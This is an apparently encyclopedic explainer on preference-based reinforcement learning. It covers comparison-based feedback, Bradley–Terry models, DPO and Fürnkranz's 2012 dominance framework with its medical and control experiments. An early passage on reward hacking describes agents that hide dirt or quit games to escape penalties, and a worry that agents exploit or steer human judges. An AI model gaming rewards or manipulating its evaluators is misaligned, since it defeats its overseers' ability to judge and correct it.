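# Preference-based reinforcement learning: training a policy from comparisons instead of rewards

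## What changes when a learner is given preferences instead of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. In the standard form, the environment returns a number, the reward, after every action, and the agent searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), a judge, usually a person, compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns from a collection of these choices instead of from rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Its best-known use today is training language models, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

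In standard reinforcement learning, the reward both measures how well the agent is doing and defines the task. Comparisons work adequately in place of rewards as feedback, but how a set of comparisons defines the task needs more explanation. That explanation starts with the standard problem, which still includes a reward.

### The standard problem

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). For a robot vacuum cleaner, it would have these parts:

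- $S$, the set of states: where the robot is, where the dirt is, how full the battery is.
- $A$, the set of actions, such as driving, turning and switching on the suction.
- $\mu(s)$, the probability that an episode starts in state $s$.
- $\delta(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition model: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It depends on nothing that happened earlier, which is what "Markov" means.
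- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.
- $r(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$; a shorter stretch cut from a trajectory is a segment. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards,

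$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

so rewards of 1, 0 and 2 with $\gamma = 0.9$ give a return of $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 2 = 2.62$. The agent's objective is the expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, the average over the random start, the random transitions and the policy's own random choices. Every policy gets one number this way. Any two policies then stand in a definite order, and "the best policy" means something.

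### Why give up the reward

Someone has to write the reward function $r$, and the field grew out of how often that goes wrong. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, observed that in many real domains numerical feedback is missing, or people define it arbitrarily because the algorithm requires it. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, the main reference work on the subject before research on language models came to dominate it, attributed the difficulties to four problems.

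One problem with rewards is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the job. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. Kaufmann and colleagues also describe agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

Reward shaping also causes problems. A reward given only when the task is complete provides almost no guidance to an agent that has just started learning, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. The reward must then both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, which is hard to balance. Some agents keep collecting the intermediate rewards and never finish the task.

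The designer also wants to avoid some outcomes no matter what. In a cancer treatment problem that Wirth and colleagues cite, the patient's death ought to carry an infinitely negative reward. Infinite rewards break the standard algorithms, so the designer picks a large finite penalty, and nothing in the problem determines how large it should be.

Trade-offs between goals raise the same difficulty in a milder form. A 2025 simulation of radiotherapy planning, *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling*, shows what such a reward looks like in practice. Each day the agent chooses a radiation dose $d$ of 1 to 4 gray, and receives

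$$r = -\frac{d}{400} + \frac{c - 5h}{100{,}000},$$

where $c$ is the number of cancer cells killed and $h$ the number of healthy cells killed. One dead healthy cell cancels five dead cancer cells. One gray of radiation costs as much as 250 cancer cells are worth. These may be sensible rates of exchange, but a designer who doubted them could only try others and look at the treatment plans that came out.

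Comparisons help most with the penalties and the trade-offs. A doctor can prefer the plan that the patient survives without saying how many points better it is, and can choose between two plans without deciding how much each cell should count. Comparisons help less against reward hacking, because a judge will mark down the run in which the vacuum cleaner hides the dirt only if the judge notices. Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing debate about this, in which critics worry that agents will learn to exploit errors in human judgement or steer the judge towards feedback that is easier to satisfy.

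### The same process with preferences in it

Wirth and colleagues define a Markov decision process with preferences (MDPP) as the tuple $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$. The states, actions, starting probabilities and transition model are the same as before, but $\rho$ replaces the reward function $r$. $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)$ is the probability that the judge prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$. It is a probability because judges make mistakes and change their minds.

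The discount factor $\gamma$ remains in the formalism even though there are no rewards to discount. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier and shorter survey, say that $\gamma$ matters only if one assumes a hidden reward behind the judge's choices. Even methods that assume one generally set $\gamma = 1$ when they score a trajectory, on the grounds that a judge shouldn't have to think about decay. Wirth and Fürnkranz took their reward-free process from work on learning from demonstrations. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) still uses the notation, writing the environment as a tuple with a blank where the reward would go.

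The learner never sees $\rho$ itself. It sees a finite set of judgements sampled from it,

$$\zeta = \{\tau_{i1} \succ \tau_{i2}\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

each the answer to one query. The answers need not come from a person. Many experiments use a program instead, and theorists speak of a comparison oracle to cover both. A common simplification is that the judge can always choose, so that $\rho(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = 1 - \rho(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)$. Some methods also admit ties, as *PrefO2O* (2026) does with a separate label for indifference. A judge may also find two trajectories incomparable, one being safer and the other faster, and then the preferences form only a partial order.

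### What the learner is supposed to produce

The learner must still produce a policy, but without rewards it has only judgements about trajectories, which makes policies harder to compare. Wirth and Fürnkranz regard the move from preferences over trajectories to preferences over policies as the key step in defining the problem. One option is to say that policy $\pi_1$ beats $\pi_2$ only when every trajectory $\pi_1$ can produce is better than every trajectory $\pi_2$ can produce. But if both policies give every action some probability, they can produce the same trajectories, so neither ever beats the other. Another option is to favour the policy that produces the preferred trajectory more often. This rule is usable, but it can produce cycles in which $\pi_1$ beats $\pi_2$, $\pi_2$ beats $\pi_3$ and $\pi_3$ beats $\pi_1$.

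In the 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues start from the probability that a policy realises a given trajectory:

$$\Pr{}_{\pi}(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, \delta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A policy satisfies the judgement $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ if it makes $\tau_1$ more probable than $\tau_2$. Since a hair's breadth would satisfy that, they ask for the difference to be as large as possible, and give each judgement a loss

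$$L(\pi, \tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = -\big(\Pr{}_{\pi}(\tau_1) - \Pr{}_{\pi}(\tau_2)\big).$$

This is a complete objective for a single judgement, but not for several. Suppose a policy can bring about four trajectories, A, B, C and D, and the judge has said A ≻ B and C ≻ D. A policy that always produces A has losses of −1 and 0 on the two judgements. One that always produces C has losses of 0 and −1, and one that tosses a coin between A and C has −½ on each. All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no policy does better on one judgement without doing worse on the other. The judgements are consistent, but they don't settle which of these policies is best, because making A more likely leaves less probability for C, and the judge hasn't compared the two.

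Contradictory preferences make the problem worse. If the judge prefers A to B one day and B to A the next, the two losses sum to zero whatever the policy does.

To get one objective the designer has to add something, and the plainest addition is a weight $\alpha_i$ for each judgement:

$$L(\pi, \zeta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, L(\pi, \zeta_i).$$

In the example, equal weights leave A, C and the coin toss tied at −1, and unequal weights break the tie. Wirth and colleagues think judgements about the best trajectories should normally count most, but that judgements about risky trajectories should count most when preventing a serious accident matters more. They also report that every algorithm they surveyed used equal weights by default and got a similar effect by querying mostly about trajectories that were already good. So learning from preferences moves some of the arbitrary constants of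 reward design into these weights, where people are less likely to look for them.

### What the judge compares

A judge can compare whole trajectories, but also single states or single actions. The choice moves work between the judge and the algorithm.

| The judge compares | Work for the judge | Work for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| two actions in the same state | heavy: must foresee where each action leads in the long run | light: take the preferred action in each state, and generalise to states nobody judged |
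| two states | somewhat less: must estimate how things will go from each state | moderate: must know which actions lead to the preferred states |
| two trajectories | lightest: sees what happened | heavy: must find out which states or actions earned the verdict |

The rows for actions and states apply only if the judge considers long-term effects. Judgements about immediate effects are easier to give but much harder to use. If someone says only that turning left looks better than turning right at this moment, an algorithm cannot weigh that against a judgement made in another state. Short-term preferences between states also don't show whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than ten visits to a good one.

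Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences the most general and most widely used form. An action preference is formally a special case that compares two trajectories one step long. With trajectory preferences, the learner faces the temporal credit assignment problem of working out which decisions led to the preference. Suppose a judge watches two robots clean for ten minutes each and prefers the one on the left. The robot on the right may have got stuck behind the sofa in minute three, or the judge may have disliked how it docked. The judge's choice gives the learner one bit of information about hundreds of decisions and doesn't identify the reason.

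The common way to work out which steps made a trajectory preferable is to assume that its value is the sum of the values of its steps, $U(\tau) = \sum_t U(s_t, a_t)$, and to look for step values that agree with many judgements at once. Steps that often appear in preferred trajectories then get high values. This requires the judge to evaluate using the same information that the state contains. If the judge sees that the robot scratched the floor but the state doesn't record scratches, the method will attribute the judge's preference to something else. Trajectories that start in different states cause another problem, because the judge may be responding to a tidy room rather than to good driving. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle this. Comparisons of short segments still became common, even though the segments seldom begin in the same state. Methods that use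 them usually assume that the judge considers only what happens within each segment.

Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, train agents both from step-by-step comparisons and from comparisons of complete trajectories. They argue that step-by-step comparisons carry more information, make credit assignment easier and often require fewer trajectories, and that they suit tasks in which a machine can easily judge single decisions.

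### Three things to learn from the answers

The algorithms share a cycle. The agent generates trajectories, the judge compares some of them, the algorithm updates whatever it is learning, and the improved policy generates new trajectories to compare. Comparisons are usually harder to obtain than trajectories because a person has to make them, so much of the design effort goes into choosing which comparisons to ask for. The algorithms differ in what they update.

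Some methods learn the policy directly from the preferences, with no intermediate model. Wirth and colleagues describe one that Aaron Wilson's group published in 2012. It keeps a probability distribution over policies and raises the probability of those whose trajectories are closer to the preferred examples than to the rejected ones. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, and for many tasks a meaningful one is about as hard to define as a reward.

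Other methods learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions the judge would prefer in a given state. The policy then chooses the action that wins the most pairwise comparisons in that state, without assigning any action a value of its own.

The remaining route is to learn a utility function, which assigns each trajectory or step a number so that the numbers reproduce the judge's choices, and then to use these numbers in place of the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Such a function is now called a reward model. Wirth and colleagues avoided the word "reward" because the estimate can change as new judgements arrive, and because the judge's real criterion may not be a function of the state at all. They point out that the learned function only needs to lead to the same best policy as that criterion.

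This last route became so dominant that *PrefO2O* describes PbRL simply as learning a reward model from comparisons. A reward model can score new trajectories without further input from the judge, developers can test it separately from the policy, and the agent can train on any amount of unlabelled experience. The alternatives were also limited for a long time. *SP3O* (2026), which itself trains no reward model, notes that many of the algorithms from before 2017 worked only with discrete states and actions, a fully parametric policy or known transition probabilities. However, a policy trained on a reward model inherits all of the model's mistakes, and training pushes it to exploit them.

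PbRL is easy to confuse with three related problems. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, whereas in PbRL the agent produces the behaviour and the judge only has to compare it. Learning with advice keeps the numerical reward and uses human hints, which may include preferences, to speed up learning. A dueling bandit learns from comparisons between options, but choosing one does not change the situation in which it makes the next choice.

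### From returns to probabilities: the Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a utility function to noisy choices takes a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in return:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

If three trajectories have returns of 3, 2 and 0, the judge prefers the 3 to the 2 with probability 0.73, the 2 to the 0 with probability 0.88, and the 3 to the 0 with probability 0.95. Adding 5 to every return makes them 8, 7 and 5 but leaves the differences between them, and therefore all three probabilities, unchanged. The zero point of the returns therefore can't be determined from any number of comparisons. Researchers have proved theorems about what else comparisons leave undetermined about a reward.

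The example also shows how much the model assumes. Expressed as odds, the three probabilities are about 2.7 to 1, 7.4 to 1 and 20 to 1, and the last is the product of the other two. The odds for 3 over 2 and for 2 over 0 therefore determine the odds for 3 over 0. Real judges need not behave this way, and the model cannot represent a judge whose preferences are circular.

Bradley–Terry belongs to a family of models that use a link function $\Phi$ to turn a difference in utility into a probability of being preferred, $P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi(u_1 - u_2)$. Kaufmann and colleagues require $\Phi$ to be increasing, so that a better trajectory has a better chance, and to satisfy $\Phi(x) = 1 - \Phi(-x)$, so that the two answers' probabilities sum to one. The second condition implies $\Phi(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The linear link, popular in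 theoretical work, is $(1+x)/2$ cut off at 0 and 1. It would make all three choices in the example certain, because each difference is at least 1. The logistic link can be derived by assuming that the judge perceives each utility with a random error and picks whichever looks larger. Errors with a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) give exactly Bradley–Terry. Normally distributed errors give a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

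Some versions multiply the difference in return by a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which represents the judge's reliability. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 raises the probability of preferring a return of 3 to a return of 2 from 0.73 to 0.88, and at $\beta = 0$ the judge chooses at random. Comparisons alone cannot show whether a strong preference comes from a reliable judge or a large difference in return, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every return leaves the probabilities the same.

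To train a reward model, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the judgements it received as probable as possible. The judge's inconsistency helps. If people prefer one trajectory to its alternative 73 times in 100, and another to its alternative 95 times in 100, the frequencies give information about how far apart the returns are in each pair, whereas a judge who never erred would reveal only their order. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* therefore treats the two cases separately, using Bradley–Terry for choices with the kind of noise that model assumes and a linear program for choices without noise. Bradley–Terry can still require an infinite penalty. If a doctor rejects every plan in which the patient dies, the probability of that choice is 1, which the model produces only when the difference in return is infinite.

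### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Authors describe many of these methods as reward-free, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some researchers use "reward-free" to mean that the environment gives no reward signal. Dong and colleagues use the term this way, stating that their model never observes a numerical reward, in training or afterwards. Their simulated judge computes its answers from a reward function, as is usual in experiments, but the learner has no access to it. Every method that learns purely from comparisons is reward-free in this sense, including those that train a reward model.

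Some papers call a method "reward-free" when it trains no reward model. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, divide methods for language models into reward-based ones, which fit a reward model and then optimise against it, and reward-free ones, which adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. Their main example of the second kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO still assumes that a reward exists and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but its derivation rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes similar direct methods outside language, also under Bradley–Terry.

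The strongest form of preference-based reinforcement learning assumes no hidden reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) starts from a preference margin $M(z, z')$, which measures how strongly the judge prefers outcome $z$ to outcome $z'$. The only requirement is that $M(z,z') = -M(z',z)$. Any ordinary reward meets it with $M(z,z') = r(z) - r(z')$, so the standard MDP is a special case. But not every margin comes from a reward, because that requires margins to add up along a chain, so that $M(z,z'') = M(z,z') + M(z',z'')$. A judge who prefers whichever robot is better on at least two of position, speed and stability can easily break that condition.

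Preference-based methods differ in whether they do without a reward signal, a reward model or a hidden reward. The usual way of training a language model with a reward model does without only the reward signal. DPO does without both the signal and the reward model, but still assumes a hidden reward.

The term "reward-free exploration" refers to a different problem, which doesn't involve preferences. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), an agent first explores an environment without any reward. It is then given any number of ordinary numerical reward functions and must compute a near-optimal policy for each from the data it has already gathered.

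## Ranking actions when some outcomes cannot be compared: the 2012 framework

The framework that Fürnkranz and colleagues published in 2012 needs no reward signal from the environment, no reward model and no assumption that a hidden reward underlies the judge's choices. It also lets the judge leave some pairs of trajectories unranked. Because there are no returns to average, the framework needs another way to determine whether one policy is better than another.

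### Chess annotations as feedback

The motivating example is chess. Earlier programs had learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves and did not use the human judgements in databases of annotated games. Annotators mark moves with six standard symbols, from ?? for a blunder to !! for an excellent move. They rate positions on a separate scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, which includes a symbol for "unclear".

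The symbols rank moves and positions without measuring them. A position where White "has the upper hand" is preferable for White to one where White "is better", but the annotation doesn't show how many more games White would win from it. In one game that Fürnkranz and colleagues reproduce, the annotator gives Black's thirteenth move a ? and comments on two alternatives. A pawn move gets ?!, which makes it slightly better than the move played, and a knight capture that leaves Black clearly lost gets ??. From these symbols, a learner could rank the three moves but couldn't assign a value to any of them.

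The mark on a position evaluates the moves that led to it, while the mark on a move evaluates what is likely to follow. An excellent move may only save a player from immediate defeat and leave a poor position. A player who overlooks a checkmate has made a bad move but may still be winning. Learning from both kinds of mark requires knowing how preferences between trajectories, states and actions are related. The 2012 framework starts with preferences between trajectories and derives the other two kinds from them.

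### A partial order on trajectories

Returns are numbers, so they put any two trajectories in order. Fürnkranz and colleagues assume less. They start from a relation $\tau_1 \succeq \tau_2$, meaning that $\tau_1$ is at least as good as $\tau_2$, and it may hold in one direction, in both or in neither:

- Strict preference, $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$: $\tau_1 \succeq \tau_2$ holds and $\tau_2 \succeq \tau_1$ does not.
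- Indifference, $\tau_1 \sim \tau_2$: both hold.
- Incomparability, $\tau_1 \perp \tau_2$: neither holds.

Incomparability usually comes from conflicting goals. Suppose one cancer treatment leaves a small tumour and severe side effects, and another leaves a large tumour and mild side effects. Refusing to rank them is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent doctor would prefer the first treatment if it left a slightly smaller tumour. A doctor who finds the treatments incomparable would consider that change an improvement but still couldn't rank the two.

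### When one policy beats another

A policy produces different trajectories with different probabilities, so comparing two policies means comparing two probability distributions. If the outcomes are completely ordered, like exam grades, one standard method is stochastic dominance, which uses only that order and doesn't require assigning the outcomes numerical values. Distribution $P$ dominates $P'$ if, for every grade, the probability of getting that grade or a better one is at least as high under $P$.

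With a partial order it is less clear which sets of outcomes should replace "this grade or better". Fürnkranz and colleagues adopt a solution that William Massey published in 1987. Call a set of trajectories increasing if it includes every trajectory that is at least as good as one of its members. One distribution then dominates another if it gives at least as much probability to every set in some chosen family of increasing sets. The family they choose has one set for each trajectory, containing that trajectory and everything at least as good:

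$$\{\tau\}^{\uparrow} = \{\tau' : \tau' \succeq \tau\}.$$

The table applies this to the cancer treatments, with probabilities from an example in the 2012 paper. The first outcome is the best, the last is the worst, and the two in the middle cannot be compared with each other.

| Outcome | Probability, policy 1 | Probability, policy 2 | This or better, policy 1 | This or better, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
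| small tumour, mild side effects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| small tumour, severe side effects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| large tumour, mild side effects | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| large tumour, severe side effects | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, "this or better" is the sum of the first two probabilities. In the third row, it is the sum of the first and third, because a small tumour with severe side effects isn't better than a large tumour with mild ones. Policy 1's value is at least as high in every row of the last two columns, so Policy 1 dominates.

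In many pairs of policies, neither dominates the other. This happens, for example, when one policy always leads to the second outcome and the other always leads to the third. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore call a policy optimal if no other policy dominates it, and there may be many such policies. An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal policy takes it there. To rank the remaining actions, they remove all the optimal policies, find the undominated policies among the rest, call their actions second-best, and then repeat the process. This ranks the actions in each state, possibly with ties. The same method ranks states, placing a state first if an undominated trajectory starts there.

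The choice of sets matters more than the example suggests. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) compares three families of increasing sets and gives an example in which they disagree. Policy X gives the four outcomes, in the table's order, probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and policy Y gives them 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.5. Under the 2012 choice, Y dominates X because it has a better chance of the best outcome and the two policies tie on the other sets. Yet Y leads to the worst outcome half the time, and X only a fifth of the time.

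The comparison misses this because "anything except the worst outcome" is an increasing set but doesn't have the form "this outcome or better" for any single outcome. If the family includes all increasing sets, neither policy dominates. In a third family, each set contains every outcome that is not "this or worse" for a given outcome, and X dominates Y. The three families always agree when the order is complete. Fürnkranz and colleagues called their family "one reasonable choice", but it could easily be the wrong one in a medical setting.

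### Preference-based policy iteration

Working out every policy's distribution over trajectories is impractical, so the algorithm estimates which actions are better by simulation. It needs a simulator that can start from any state. A simulated run from a chosen state is called a roll-out. The algorithm begins with a random policy and then works as follows:

1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, take a pair of actions. For each action, set the simulator to that state, take the action, and follow the current policy from then on. Repeat this several times.
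3. Test whether the roll-outs that began with one action are significantly better than those that began with the other. If they are, store the result as a training example: "in state $s$, action $a$ is better than action $a'$". If not, store nothing.
4. Do the same for the other pairs of actions and the other states.
5. Train a model on the stored examples to rank all the actions in any state. The new policy takes the action at the top of the ranking.
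6. Return to step 2 with the new policy, until the policy stops changing or a set number of rounds has passed.

With roll-outs, the judge only compares finished trajectories and does not have to predict where each action leads. The method then learns to rank actions, whereas Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method learns to rank whole policies.

Step 3 can take two forms. Where the simulator gives rewards, the algorithm can compare the two actions' average returns. Where it doesn't, the algorithm counts how often a trajectory from one action beats a trajectory from the other and applies a sign test, which checks whether the wins are too lopsided to be chance. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, the first version of this work, from 2011, had defined a preference between actions by that count:

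$$a \succ_s a' \iff P\big(\tau(a) \succ \tau(a')\big) > P\big(\tau(a') \succ \tau(a)\big),$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the random trajectory that follows from taking $a$ in state $s$.

The 2012 framework uses stochastic dominance to define a better policy, but its algorithm counts wins to test for a better action. These two criteria can disagree. In the example from Rahmani and colleagues, suppose one patient is treated under policy X and another under policy Y. The first patient does better with probability 0.40, the second does better with probability 0.34, and otherwise the outcomes are equal or incomparable. Counting wins therefore favours X, while the 2012 definition of dominance favours Y.

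Later work mostly discusses the framework's win-counting rule for policies. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes this rule to Fürnkranz and colleagues and doesn't mention dominance over increasing sets. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) reports that most preference-based methods of the time relied on the rule, and relates it to Condorcet voting, in which one candidate beats another if more voters prefer the first.

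### Label ranking

The model in step 5 is a label ranker, which puts all the labels in order for each input instead of assigning just one, as an ordinary classifier does. Here the input is a state and the labels are the actions.

Fürnkranz and colleagues build the ranker by pairwise comparison, training a separate small model for each pair of actions. With $k$ actions, this requires $k(k-1)/2$ models, so three actions need 3 models and seventeen need 136. Given a state, the model for actions $i$ and $j$ outputs a score $f_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. This score counts as a vote for $i$, and $1 - f_{ij}$ counts as a vote for $j$. The ranker orders the actions by their total votes.

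For example, a cart can move left, stay still or move right. In some state the models give left 0.9 against staying still, left 0.6 against right, and staying still 0.3 against right. Left then has 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 votes, right has 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and staying still has 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The policy moves left, and moving right is the more promising alternative to explore.

The algorithm it extends, approximate policy iteration by Lagoudakis and Parr, uses a classifier instead. It performs the same roll-outs but stores a training example only if one action is significantly better than all the others in that state. If two of four actions are equally good and both are clearly better than the other two, no single action is best, so the classifier learns nothing from that state. The label ranker can learn from all four preferences that the roll-outs revealed. It can also learn from a comparison between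 two poor actions.

### First study: balancing a pole and driving out of a valley

Fürnkranz and colleagues used two standard control problems to test whether the additional comparisons help. In the inverted pendulum, the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and a policy succeeds if it balances the pole for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. In the mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a steep valley, and a policy succeeds if it needs fewer than 75 steps. Both problems normally have three actions. The researchers added versions with 5, 9 and 17 actions by dividing the same range of forces more finely, which makes neighbouring actions more alike and a single best action harder to identify.

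They compared three methods: the classifier, a label ranker given only the information the classifier had (that the best action beats each of the others), and the full preference-based method. Including the second method separates the effect of the additional data from the effect of switching to a ranker.

The experiments covered every combination of five numbers of sampled states, five numbers of roll-outs and three significance levels. Each of the 75 combinations was run ten times, giving 750 runs per method on each version of each problem. As the number of actions grew, the classifier and the restricted ranker succeeded less often, while the full method's success rate stayed about the same. The full method also usually needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. Since the restricted ranker declined along with the classifier, the full method's advantage came from the additional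 comparisons.

The amount of training data supports the same conclusion. The table shows how many sampled states produced at least one training example and how many of the possible action pairs produced one.

| Problem | Actions | States used, classifier | States used, full method | Pairs used, classifier | Pairs used, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
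| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

In the pendulum problem with nine actions, each state has 36 pairs of actions to compare. From the same roll-outs, the full method learned roughly 20 preferences per state on average, while the classifier learned the equivalent of roughly 2.

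Another experiment compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state, which let the agent visit more states. For a given number of preferences, this worked about as well as comparing all the actions, but it required more simulation. Rolling out five actions in one state allows ten comparisons, because each action can be compared with the four others. Rolling out two actions in each of five states takes twice as many rollouts and allows only five comparisons.

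This study used ordinary numerical rewards. The algorithm preferred the action with the higher average return when the difference was significant, so it lacked only a reward model. Fürnkranz and colleagues chose this set-up because the classifier can't run without rewards. The results show that a learner benefits from keeping all its comparisons, but not that it can manage without a reward signal.

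### Second study: choosing chemotherapy doses

The second study did remove the reward signal. It used a simulation of cancer treatment by Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), who had trained a policy with a numerical reward. Their reward was −60 if the patient died and +15 if the tumour disappeared, with values of 5, 0 or −5 for smaller changes in tumour size and wellness. Fürnkranz and colleagues count four thresholds and eight scores that the designer has to choose, and consider such numbers extremely hard to set in medicine. They also report that the earlier team had noticed that these numbers strongly affected the results. Zhao and colleagues made a weaker claim, writing that it was unclear how changing the numbers would affect the treatment and that the question deserved further work.

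The simulated treatment lasts six months. Each month the policy observes the tumour size $Y$ and the toxicity $X$, which measures the side effects, and chooses a dose $D$ of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. The two quantities then change by

$$\Delta Y = 0.15\,\max(X, X_0) - 1.2\,(D - 0.5), \qquad \Delta X = 0.1\,\max(Y, Y_0) + 1.2\,(D - 0.5),$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are the values at the start. A tumour that reaches zero doesn't return. The risk of death in a month grows with the sum of the two, at a rate of $\exp(X + Y - 4)$.

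If a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a month on the highest dose shrinks the tumour to 0.98 and raises toxicity to 1.25. A month on the lowest dose lets the tumour grow to 2.06 and lowers toxicity to 0.17. Tumour size and toxicity add up to about 2.2 in both cases, so the risk of dying that month is about 16% either way. As long as there is a tumour, a higher dose immediately exchanges tumour growth for an equal amount of toxicity. A policy can save lives only through later effects, for example by eliminating the tumour and then reducing the dose.

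In place of the reward, the study used three rules for comparing trajectories:

- If the patient survives in one trajectory and dies in the other, survival is better.
- If the patient dies in both, the trajectories are incomparable.
- If the patient survives in both, one trajectory is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity during the treatment and its final tumour size are both no larger. If each is better on one measure, they are incomparable.

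The designer still has to choose what to measure, such as the highest toxicity instead of the average, but no longer has to decide how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour.

For training, the researchers generated 1,000 patients with random starting conditions. For every pair of doses in a state, the algorithm simulated ten pairs of trajectories and applied the sign test at a significance level of 0.1. If all ten pairs are comparable, a dose needs at least eight wins to pass the test. Incomparable pairs count for neither dose.

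They then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, against the four constant doses and a policy that chose doses at random. Averaged over the patients, no policy was better than another on both toxicity and tumour size. This is weak evidence for the learned policy, because the random policy wasn't beaten either. A stricter standard also allows mixtures of two constant doses, since a hospital could give some patients one dose and the rest the other, and so reach any average between the two. Some mixture outperformed the random policy on both measures, but none outperformed the learned one. Finally, the researchers ranked the six policies by each patient's probability of surviving the whole treatment. The learned policy had the best average rank, and the difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The 2011 version of the paper didn't include this survival test.

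The study shows that an agent can learn a sensible treatment policy from a partial order. It doesn't show that preferences lead to better treatment than the −60 reward did, because Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't test a reward-trained policy alongside their own. The earlier policy trained with that reward had also achieved a higher survival probability than every constant dose in its own simulated trial.

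A program, rather than a doctor, made all the comparisons by applying the three rules to simulated trajectories. Replacing the program with a person would be hard. Four doses form six pairs, so at ten comparisons per pair, one state takes 60 comparisons. With one state from each of the 1,000 patients, a doctor would have to make 60,000 comparisons in every round of policy iteration.

The chess annotations went unused for a related reason. The algorithm must generate its own trajectories and have them compared, whereas the annotations cover games people have already played. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggested combining the two sources of preferences, but expected roll-outs with a weak chess policy to be unreliable.

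### Learning from pairs the judge won't rank

The framework allows trajectories to be incomparable, but the algorithm learns nothing from them. They only make it harder for a pair of actions to pass the sign test. The label ranker then ranks all the actions in a complete order, including those the judge would have refused to rank.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this wastes information, because a refusal shows where the judge's goals conflict. They let the judge answer that the first trajectory is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. They assume that the judge has a separate hidden reward for each goal, and extend the Bradley–Terry model so that "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences on the separate goals diverge.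 With two goals and moderate parameter values, a trajectory that is 3 units better on both goals wins with probability 0.84. If it is 3 units better on one and 3 units worse on the other, the judge answers "incomparable" with probability 0.94.

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the training loss is a convex function of the difference in utility, so reducing the loss step by step leads to the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that meets some basic requirements for the four answers has a loss that is convex in this way, so training can settle on a fit that isn't the best one. They assume the number of goals is known in advance.

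### From local preferences to a good policy

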